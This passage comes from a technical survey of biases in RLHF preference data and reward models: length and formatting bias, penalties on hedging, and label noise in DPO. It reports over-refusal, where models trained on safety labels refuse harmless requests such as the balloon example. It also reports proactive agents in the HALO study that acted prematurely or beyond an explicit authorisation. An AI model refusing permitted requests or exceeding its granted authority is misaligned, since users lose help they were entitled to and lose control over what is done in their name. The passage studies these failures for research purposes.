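To isolate the effect of format, the researchers took answers that contained a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and gave them to automated judges, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would favour the formatted version 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text 89.5% of the time and lists 75.75% of the time. One reward model favoured bold text 98% of the time but was almost neutral on lists, at 50.5%. The researchers did not show these pairs to people, so the results measure the biases of automated judges, which developers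 use as substitutes for human ones.

A reward model can learn a strong bias of this kind from a format preference too small to notice in a dataset's averages. The researchers trained one on preference pairs after removing every example with bold text or lists, and it favoured lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that rewarded lists, equal to just 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. The same 0.7% share of pairs rewarding bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

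Style can also outweigh a factual error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Style control in chatbot arenas

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes between pairs of answers, so a preference for long answers could place a model above a more accurate one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's developers tried to correct for this. The ordinary ranking uses a Bradley–Terry regression to give each model one strength score. The developers added terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression then estimates each model's strength while holding these four features constant.

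For each feature, they divide the difference between the two answers by their total, then put the result on a common scale:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length makes the measure depend on relative length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by 20 tokens, so the measure is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but the measure is 20/60, or about 0.33.

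Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With one extra unit of length on this scale, an answer would have about a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong model, instead of 50%. When the developers controlled for format but not length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists included part of the effect of length, just as the apparent effect of length includes part of the effect of correctness in the invented example.

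The correction changed the August 2024 ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version that also controls for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds.

LMSYS acknowledges that style control has a weakness when style and quality vary together. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The regression includes a strength score for each model but not whether each answer was correct. If a model's longer answers are also more often correct, the regression attributes some of the effect of correctness to length. In the invented example, a regression without correctness gave length a weight of 1.39 when the true figure was 0.84. Subtracting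 the larger figure would penalise a model whose extra words were useful.

The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and format, but it does not rank them by correctness. The developers proposed randomised trials as a remedy. Format is fairly easy to randomise, since software can add or remove bold text without changing the words. Length is harder, because a shorter version usually leaves something out, so someone has to check that it still meets the same requirements.

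### Preferences that are hard to check or describe

Length and formatting are easy to count, but many other qualities are not. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences a program could check, how much a written description could capture, and how much was left over. They collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including software and mathematics. They took these judgments from decisions people had already made, such as merging a pull request or accepting an answer on a mathematics forum, rather than hiring annotators.

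For each of 42 tasks, they built three models to predict those decisions. The first used only programs, such as a test of whether a patch runs. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained on the texts and decisions, which could learn patterns that nobody had described. The researchers measured how far each model's AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score expected from guessing. If the trained model scored 0.80 and the model with written criteria scored 0.74, the criteria would account for 0.24 of the available 0.30, or 80% of the predictable preference. The criteria would miss the remaining 20%, which the title calls tacit.

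This unexplained share was 8% to 28% for the software tasks and 8% to 26% for the mathematics tasks. Programs alone left more unexplained, at least 20% in mathematics. So even in these fields, checks that a developer might treat as a complete measure of quality don't fully explain what people choose.

The criteria that best predicted decisions mixed correctness with style:

| Decision | Most predictive program checks | Most predictive written criteria |
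|---|---|---|
| Maintainers merge a pull request | No working test breaks; failing tests now pass; the patch applies and the tests run | The message explains what changed and why; it has a clear structure and links to the issue; the change has one purpose and is easy to review |
| A user accepts a mathematics answer | Basic formatting checks; a machine-checkable proof; correct formulas | Every step follows; the argument is brief and clear; there are no hidden assumptions |

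For accepted mathematics answers, the automated correctness checks reached an AUROC of at most 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for the written criteria. This gap does not show that people accept mathematics for its style, because whether every step follows is a question of correctness, even though a program struggles to check it in ordinary prose. Most answers that compete for acceptance may also be correct, which would leave people to choose between them on clarity. The split into checkable, describable and tacit parts therefore differs from the split between correctness and style.

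Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for the remainder. They kept searching for criteria until new ones added almost nothing, improved the instructions to the judging models, and tested other ways of combining the scores. These changes did not eliminate the remainder. But no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert's list might capture more. The researchers also trained the full model only once per task and, for most tasks, could not separate shared tastes from individual differences.

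The decisions are also imperfect records of preference, since a merged pull request reflects the maintainer's priorities as well as the patch. The percentages are shares of what the trained model could predict, so a remainder of 28% does not mean that 28% of rejections came from tacit taste.

The figures also leave out some of the effect of style. The researchers treated certain surface features as distractions and removed their influence, for example by comparing texts of similar length. They note that the results therefore describe choices among texts already alike in those respects. If a preference for longer texts influenced the original decisions, part of that effect would be missing from all three shares.

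### Discovering style features from the data

A regression can only measure the features that someone thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way of finding features in the data instead. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. Then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that expresses each difference using a few features from a larger set. Here it learned 32 features per dataset and used about four for each pair.
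2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe what separates the responses. To check the description, have another language model apply it to 300 new pairs, and discard it if the results do not match the feature.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to winning, while controlling for the difference in length.

In Chatbot Arena votes, the use of headings, lists and bold text was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, even after adjusting for length. Reddit users favoured informal language and slang, which was associated with a 7-point increase in win rate, while annotators in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, disliked informality. A developer who combines these datasets would be training a model on conflicting preferences about tone.

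The features captured much of what made the labels predictable. On average, they achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method cannot measure how much correctness affects the labels, because Movva and colleagues removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They expected correctness to dominate the labels on those questions and thought embeddings were unlikely to represent it. The results are also correlations, so an answer with headings may win because it is better organised. A team could put the features it finds this way into the regression described earlier, along with a verifier's verdict on each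 answer.

The method also depends on how the responses in a pair differ. If both responses always use lists, the votes can't be used to learn what people think of lists. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM, which came from 21 language models, varied in style and tone. Another dataset, in which one model wrote four answers reflecting different values, varied more in content. A team can check how its responses differ before paying for labels, since the first two steps need only the responses.

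Other methods look for features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on top of such features, has a language model describe them, and sorts them by whether they are associated with preferred or rejected responses. One feature associated with preferred responses covers structured, analytical text about calculations, programming or mathematical reasoning. This description does not show whether the model rewards sound reasoning or just text that looks like reasoning. A developer could check by testing the model on well-structured wrong answers.

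In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models describe a person who would prefer the chosen answer and a person who would prefer the rejected one. From BeaverTails, a dataset of questions on sensitive subjects, they used only answers labeled safe. In this dataset, the words most typical of people who would prefer the chosen answers included "meticulous", while those for the rejected answers included "concise". Three doctoral students who read a sample of the descriptions found both kinds of person plausible, but thought fewer users would resemble those who preferred the rejected answers. Many of these answers may have lost because they suited a less common taste.

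### When style is part of quality

A style weight can reflect a real difference in value, so not every one should be removed as bias. Suppose two patches pass the same tests, but one is so hard to follow that the next developer will need a day to change it safely. Maintainers have good reason to choose the other patch. The written criteria for merged code in the study by Spangher and colleagues are consistent with this, since a change with one purpose and a clear explanation saves the reviewer work.

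Clarity may also explain part of what the written criteria missed. Two people read texts that the trained model rated highly but the criteria rated poorly. They found distinguishing signs in 62% of the texts, and clear writing accounted for about half of those. They could recognise clarity but often struggled to describe it further. Removing everything a verifier cannot check would discard some of this value.

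Still, people disagree about which style is best. In *Diverging Preferences*, verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so a model that always writes at length will disappoint some users. A general reward for style also helps wrong answers, which in the invented example gain as much from being longer as right ones do. When an automated judge favours bold text 98% of the time in otherwise identical answers, the benefit to readers probably doesn't explain all of that preference.

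A developer can test whether a style feature helps by measuring how it affects people who use the output. Readers could answer questions about two versions of an explanation, or programmers could modify two versions of the same code while someone records their time and mistakes. If a feature makes a clear difference, it belongs in the acceptability standard for that kind of task.

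## Finding how far caution drives the labels

Caution, like style, can lead a reviewer to reject an output that is probably fine, and the rejection can still be sensible. To measure how much caution affects the labels, a team has to separate how likely the reviewer thinks a mistake is from how bad the reviewer thinks it would be.

### Why a careful reviewer rejects good work

Suppose that accepting a good item gains $G$, accepting a faulty one loses $C$, and rejecting an item changes nothing. If the chance of a fault is $p$, accepting is worthwhile only when

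$$(1-p)\,G > p\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{G}{G + C}$$

If accepting a faulty item loses nine times as much as accepting a good one gains, a reviewer should reject any item whose chance of being faulty is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A reviewer with 100 items that are each 12% likely to be faulty should therefore reject them all, because accepting them would gain 88 units and lose 12 × 9 = 108. If the reviewer's judgments are calibrated, about 88 of the 100 rejected items are acceptable.

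The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many items fall near the threshold. In this invented queue of 1,000 items, the reviewer's estimates are calibrated:

| Judged chance of a fault | Items | Acceptable items | Decision if gain and loss are equal | Decision if the loss is nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 700 | 672 | Accept | Accept |
| 12% | 200 | 176 | Accept | Reject |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | Reject | Reject |

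When the two kinds of error carry equal penalties, the reviewer rejects 100 items, of which 40% are acceptable. When the penalty ratio is nine to one, the reviewer rejects 300, of which 72% are acceptable. The work and the reviewer's skill are the same in both cases.

A reviewer may also reject good work because of poor calibration. If a reviewer judges items 12% likely to be faulty but only 3% are, accepting 100 of them would gain 97 and lose 27, so rejecting them would be a mistake even at the nine-to-one ratio. Poor calibration and caution produce the same label, so to tell them apart, a team can ask reviewers to write down the chance of a fault before they decide, then check a sample of the items. Reviewers with inflated estimates need feedback on their accuracy, while those with accurate estimates and a low threshold for rejection may need to agree with the team on how serious an error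 is.

The calculation also leaves out any harm from rejecting an item. If that harm is half as large as the benefit of a good acceptance, perhaps because the author has to revise the work, the threshold rises to 15% and the reviewer should accept the items at 12%. Reviewers who are blamed for bad acceptances but face no consequences for needless rejections will tend to reject more than their organisation would want.

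Adding reviewers does not remove a shared threshold, just as it does not remove a shared taste in style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If working conditions push many annotators' judgments in the same direction, averaging those judgments does not remove the shift. This is a hypothesis, which they plan to test but have no data on yet.

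### Hedged and plain answers

Caution takes three common forms in preference data. An annotator may prefer a refusal over an answer, a hedged statement ("I'm not sure, but I think it's 212 °F") over a plain one, or an AI agent that does less over one that does more. Annotators can also prefer the less cautious option, and they often prefer plain statements over hedged ones.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators were penalizing uncertainty without rewarding certainty.

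These counts do not control for correctness, and hedged answers may be wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, and 32% of the answers that expressed uncertainty were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. Some annotators may have rejected a hedged text because it contained an error rather than because it was hedged.

A reward model trained on the same datasets had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and uncertain statements would give the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The test used short, formulaic responses, so the gap may be smaller in longer answers.

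People also choose confident falsehoods over admissions of ignorance. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed participants pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know. They told participants that in one response the model admitted it might not know the answer, and that the other response contained false information. Participants chose the falsehood in 247 of 355 cases (69.6%). In a second experiment, participants also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the falsehood in 273 of 400 cases (68%).

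The same participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, so their choices did not match their stated priorities. The falsehood delayed them briefly at most, and they might choose differently if they had to act on the answer. In the second experiment, participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the rest, about 11 people with five choices each, chose it in only 8 of 54 cases.

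Newer reward models are still biased against hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined. They began answers to knowledge and reasoning questions with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored a wrong answer above its hedged version significantly more often than not. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge did not change the answer, so differences in correctness cannot explain this result.

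Fein and colleagues propose a ranking for models that are capable of the task:

1. a plain correct answer
2. a hedged correct answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer

A team can use this ranking to check its labels by taking pairs that differ mainly in hedging, having a verifier check the answers, and counting how often the hedged version loses. There is good reason to prefer the plain answer when both are correct, but preferring it when both are wrong rewards overconfidence.

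Annotators can also judge hedging directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), annotators compared how well two versions of an assistant expressed uncertainty and were told to ignore whether the answers were correct. These labels record whether a hedge was natural and useful, but a verifier still has to check whether the hedged answer was wrong.

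### How labels lead to needless refusals

Safety labels are meant to show a model which requests to refuse, but they can also lead it to refuse harmless ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem while collecting human safety data. Annotators rated four responses to each request from 1 to 7. When the model should have refused, a short, polite refusal earned a 7, a wordy one earned less, and a response with disallowed content earned a 1. The first model trained with these ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The researchers found too few low-rated refusals in the comparisons for harmless requests.

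The individual labels could all have been right. Suppose refusals win 98 comparisons on harmful requests and lose 2 on harmless ones. A reward model with a single weight for refusing, whatever the request, would fit these data best with a weight of

$$\log\frac{98}{2} \approx 3.9$$

The model would then predict that a refusal wins 98% of the time, even when the request is harmless. If refusals also lost 98 comparisons on harmless requests, the best single weight would be zero, and the model could improve only by distinguishing between kinds of request. A team can check for this problem before training by counting how often refusals win and lose for each kind.

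Mu and colleagues corrected the data, but the model trained on human safety labels still refused more harmless requests than one trained only for helpfulness. They also tested rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks simple statements about a response, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. Written rules then rank the combinations, so that a refusal ranks low when the request is harmless. Human evaluators compared the three models:

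| Training | Harmless requests not refused | Responses without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety labels added | 84.7% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals but let through some disallowed content that the human labels had prevented. The rate of needless refusals also depends on the requests. On XSTest, a public set of harmless requests with alarming wording, the model trained on human labels refused 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the other two models.

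Vague instructions can cause needless caution as well. Mu and colleagues warn that annotators fall back on their own biases when the instructions leave gaps. In one of their experiments, some annotators judging responses to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. Those responses looked safe, but the number would not have helped users in other countries.

Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training still often increases refusals of harmless requests. They mix harmless requests into their training to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

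The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless requests, while a copy trained only on the rationales complied with 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

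Rationales that named the specific danger worked better still, with 80% compliance on the harmless requests and 4% to 5% on the harmful ones. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals lead a model to rely on superficial cues, such as the words "blow up". Their models learned from example responses, not preference pairs, so the result does not show that the wording of preferred refusals affects a reward model in the same way. A team could test this by rewriting the refusals in its preference pairs and training a second reward model on them.

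A team has to decide what counts as a refusal before it can measure any of these effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators disagreed about roughly 11% of responses to XSTest prompts. These included responses that asked for clarification, corrected a false premise, or mentioned a limitation before giving some help. A separate category for partial help would keep these cases from inflating the refusal count. The form should also record how a response refuses, since both responses refused in a fifth of the disputed MultiPref pairs.

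### Agents that do too much

An AI agent can be cautious by doing less. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied proactive agents, which look for ways to help without being asked. They simulated the email, calendars, messages and files of 50 people, and had ten models decide at various points in 400 scenarios whether to step in. An agent could do nothing, alert the user, prepare something such as a draft, or take an action such as sending a message.

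Twenty experts judged 8,000 responses, giving one verdict on each. They accepted a response if its help was useful, based on the available evidence, and suitable in timing and scope. They also accepted inaction when the agent was right to hold back.

The experts rejected 3,575 responses, or about 45%. In 2,188 of those rejections (61.2%), they marked the timing as premature, the scope as excessive, or both. Doing too little, through inaction or insufficient help, accounts for about 22% of the rejections.

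The experts accepted about 74% of the decisions to do nothing and 53% of the interventions. That difference alone does not show a bias towards inaction, because the agents may have held back mainly when this was clearly right. Comparing decisions made in the same situation is more informative. The experts rejected 238 well-timed actions as excessive, and in 178 of those cases (75%) they accepted an alert or a draft from another model at the same point in the scenario. They seem to have objected more to how much the agent did than to its offering help.

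Pei and colleagues count good timing and scope as part of acceptability, so the 2,188 rejected responses are faulty by their standard, not acceptable work lost to caution. In one scenario, a stored authorisation allows a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". The expert accepts the message from an agent that sends exactly those words. Another agent adds a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the expert marks its message as excessive. This second message is incorrect because it breaks an explicit limit.

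A reminder that arrives a little early is harder to judge. It may break no stated limit, and whether it is useful or annoying depends on the user. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline responses would help one person and intrude on another, and that their experts had broadly similar backgrounds. Each response has only one verdict, so readers cannot tell from the data how often a second expert would have disagreed.

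A developer with a different standard would need to regrade the rejected responses, checking separately whether each one exceeded the agent's authority, came too early to be useful, or contained other errors. Experts could record other problems, such as unsupported claims, alongside bad timing, so some premature responses would fail any reasonable standard.

### Varying the stakes

The most direct way to measure caution is to change what an error would cost while keeping the output the same:

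1. Collect outputs whose correctness a verifier or an expert has already checked, including some faulty ones.
2. Write two settings that differ only in the cost of an error. A script might run on a disposable test copy or on a live payment system.
3. Assign the settings at random, and show each reviewer a given output in only one of them.
4. Ask for an acceptability verdict, the chance of a fault, and a decision to accept or reject.
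5. Compare the rejection rates for correct and faulty outputs separately.

The requirements must stay the same in both settings. If the payment system also needs an audit log, a script without one is unacceptable there, so rejecting it is not evidence of caution.

Suppose a team finds these rates:

| Outputs | Rejected at low stakes | Rejected at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12% | 34% |
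| Faulty | 80% | 90% |

Higher stakes add 22 percentage points to the rejection rate for correct outputs. With 200 correct outputs in each setting, the 95% margin of error for this increase is about 8 points. In the high-stakes setting, the increase accounts for about 65% of rejections of correct outputs. The other 12 points could come from style, reviewers' mistakes, or caution that reviewers apply even when little is at stake.

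The faulty outputs help rule out another explanation, that reviewers check more closely when more is at stake. Closer checking should make them reject more faulty outputs but not more correct ones. If they reject more of both, they have probably become stricter, though they may also be checking more closely.

If rejections rise but the reviewers' estimates of the chance of a fault stay the same, the reviewers have lowered their threshold for rejecting an answer. If the estimates rise too, the reviewers are treating a more serious fault as a more likely one, and discussing how serious faults are will not correct that.

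Imaginary stakes may not affect people much, so a team can attach points or payments to the decision. It could adapt the game that Zhou and colleagues used to study trust in hedged answers. Participants saw an AI system's answer to a difficult trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Relying on a correct answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. So a participant should look the answer up whenever the chance of an error exceeds 50%.

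If the penalty were nine points, the threshold would fall to 10%. Reviewers should then change their decision only on outputs they consider between 10% and 50% likely to be faulty. Someone who rejects an output they consider 5% likely to be faulty under both penalties is responding to something other than the points. Zhou and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, so their results do not show how much changing it would affect people's decisions.

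The method also works for comparisons. Take the earlier choice between a one-line patch and a working rewrite of a shared function. If reviewers choose the one-line patch 55% of the time for a prototype and 80% of the time for a payment system, the log-odds rise by

$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 1.39 - 0.20 = 1.19$$

Correctness and style are the same in both settings, so they cancel out in the weighted sum and the change of 1.19 comes from the risk term. This holds only if reviewers care equally about style in both settings. The team can check this by including pairs that differ in style but carry the same risk, and seeing whether reviewers' choices on those pairs are the same in both settings.

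Comparing situations that already differ in their stakes is a weaker test. In HALO, for example, some scenarios involve a possible loss and others an optional benefit. The experts rejected about 44% of the responses in each group, but the scenarios also differed in what the agents could do and which response was right, so stakes may still have affected the experts' decisions.

Refusals are harder to test because the stakes can change which response is correct. A nurse who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous may need a direct answer, while someone in distress who asks the same question may need a more guarded one. Separate graders should therefore confirm that the response is acceptable in both settings before the team attributes a difference in the labels to caution.

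### When to keep caution as a requirement

Some caution belongs in the acceptability standard. An agent that sends messages or spends money should stay within the user's authority, and the standard can include written limits on this and on actions that nobody can undo. A response that breaks one of these limits is then unacceptable, and reviewers no longer have to guess how much risk the developer will tolerate.

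A standard can also require honesty about uncertainty. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale on which an entirely wrong answer scores 1 if confident and 2 if not, and "I don't know" scores 3. This scale would rate the response that admits ignorance above the falsehood that participants chose 68% of the time in the experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues. A developer who trained only on the participants' choices would reward answers that the scale rates lowest.

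Hedging is worth keeping when it helps people spot errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested two ways of placing hedges in an AI system's turns. When the hedges were on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the system's own uncertainty determined the placement, the hedges fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones and had no significant effect on acceptance. A rule that rewarded any hedging would not distinguish between these two placements.

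The right amount of caution also depends on how the model will be used. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model used for entertainment could express certainty on weaker evidence than one used for a critical task. Labels from reviewers who imagined the model being used in a hospital may therefore be a poor guide for a trivia app, even if every reviewer was calibrated.

Caution is less worth keeping when it comes from overestimating risk or from a reviewer's wish to avoid blame. Refusing a request that the developer's policy clearly allows should also count as a failure, and the dataset needs enough pairs in which such a refusal is the rejected answer.

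For the remaining cases, a team can record the estimated chance of a fault and the assumed harm of an error with each decision, and keep "rejected as too risky" separate from "unacceptable". Another developer can then apply a different threshold without collecting new labels. For example, a developer would reject an output judged 12% likely to be faulty for a payment system where an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, but accept it for a prototype where the two are equal.

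## Training on pairs whose rejected side may be acceptable

A team that has recorded acceptability, style and risk separately can decide how to use each label in training. If the data records only which answer was preferred, standard training steers the model away from every rejected answer, whatever the reason for the rejection.

### What 1,000 pairs teach a reward model

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs. In 400 correctness pairs, both answers are equally long but only one is right, and annotators choose the right answer 90% of the time. In 600 length pairs, both answers are right but one is a unit longer, say 100 words, and annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time.

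The rejected answer is correct in all 600 length pairs. It is also correct in the 40 correctness pairs where annotators chose the wrong answer, so 640 of the 1,000 rejected answers are correct.

A Bradley–Terry reward model that scores answers on correctness and length fits one weight to each kind of pair:

$$w_c = \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20 \qquad w_s = \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85$$

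A wrong answer that is three units longer than a right one gains about 2.54 points for its length and loses 2.20 for its error. The model therefore scores the wrong answer higher and predicts it would be preferred 59% of the time. The two scores are equal when the wrong answer is about 2.6 units longer.

No annotator made that choice, because the dataset has no pair with a long wrong answer and a short right one. The prediction assumes that every extra unit of length is worth as much as the first. A neural network might learn a different curve, but the team could not use these 1,000 pairs to check whether it was right. Collecting more length pairs would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. The team needs pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is right.

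### What DPO does to an acceptable rejected answer

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from a version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both answers say she was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave each a quality score of 8.5. The dataset marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, but apart from the "Confidence: 95%" added to the chosen answer, they differ mainly in wording. Guo and colleagues point out that DPO keeps pushing down the rejected answer even when the model scores the two equally.

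A formula in Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, shows how far this can go. If a share $q$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, the ideal DPO model multiplies the original odds of producing A instead of B by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

β is the DPO setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. For a length pair with $q$ = 70%, the factor is 2.3 when β is 1, 5.4 when β is 0.5, and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model that began by giving the two correct answers equally often would almost never give the shorter one, although 30% of people prefer it. Training usually stops before it reaches this theoretical result, so the actual change may be smaller.

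The formula fixes only the odds between the two answers. It does not determine where the rejected answer's probability goes. Suppose that, before training, a model gives a short correct answer 30% of the time, a long correct answer 30% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 40%. The annotator prefers the short answer, and training moves the odds between the correct answers to five to one. Two of the possible results are:

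| Answer | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct (chosen) | 30% | 56% | 25% |
| Long and correct (rejected) | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Wrong | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| All correct answers | 60% | 67% | 30% |

The DPO loss on this pair is the same in both results. Training produces result A if it can adjust the two answers without affecting any others. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, and two correct answers often share most of their words. Lowering the probability of the long answer can therefore lower that of the short one too, as in result B, and the lost probability goes to answers that are not in the pair. If the rejected answer had been wrong, lowering its probability would at least have made one error less likely.

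A developer can check for this by tracking the probability of the chosen answer during training and having a verifier grade fresh samples from the model, since either result can occur while the loss is falling.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers often study unreliable preference data by reversing some of the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, grouped them into four pairs, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to determine the "true" preference for each pair. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the smaller model with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the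 untrained version.

Their most quoted result, that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, applies only at high noise rates. Below 30% noise, an extra 10 points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points, while above 40% they could reduce it by 20 to 30. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, and it did harm at 50%. Increasing β or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, generally did not help.

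In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that reward models tolerate a lot of label noise. They flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy at picking the chosen answer.

These percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%. The 78.9% figure was the lowest and came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. Most of the other combinations kept more than 90%.

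The two studies also measure different things. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Randomly flipping labels preserves that order on average, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but it shrinks the gap between the scores. Shen and colleagues saw this when they added noise, as the predicted chance of the chosen answer winning moved towards 50%. Gao and colleagues measured the answers a model wrote after training, which can get worse when the signal becomes weak.

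The shrinking is uneven, which affects the result for the 1,000 pairs. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the right answer wins 66% of correctness pairs instead of 90%, and the longer answer wins 58% of length pairs instead of 70%. The correctness weight falls from 2.20 to 0.66 and the length weight from 0.85 to 0.32. A wrong answer then needs to be only 2.1 units longer to score as high as a right one, down from 2.6. Random mistakes weaken strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones, so they can make style relatively more important even when they do not favour any style.

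*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some datasets tolerate flipped preference labels better than others. It shows that, given enough data, the error rate can stay near zero as the flip rate rises if examples with opposite preferences form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation. When the clusters overlap, the model needs many more examples. Two correct answers may differ clearly in length but only slightly in quality, so a model could still learn a preference for length at a flip rate that hides a subtle difference in reasoning.

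None of these experiments tests what happens when the labels reflect a shared taste. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the reward model that defined the correct labels was trained on human preferences. If the annotators liked long summaries, a label favouring the longer of two accurate summaries would count as correct and the opposite label as noise.

### Losses that correct for flipped labels

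Several variants of DPO try to limit the damage from flipped labels. Let $p$ be the model's estimate of the chance that the recorded winner beats the recorded loser:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\bigr)$$

Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log p$, so each training step pushes the two answers in a pair apart with a strength proportional to $1 - p$.

Label-smoothed DPO, or cDPO, treats each label as probably right but possibly reversed, with an assumed flip rate ε:

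$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon\log(1-p)$$

The push becomes $1 - p - \varepsilon$. It reaches zero when the model gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and reverses above that, so training never drives the probability to 1.

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p + \varepsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

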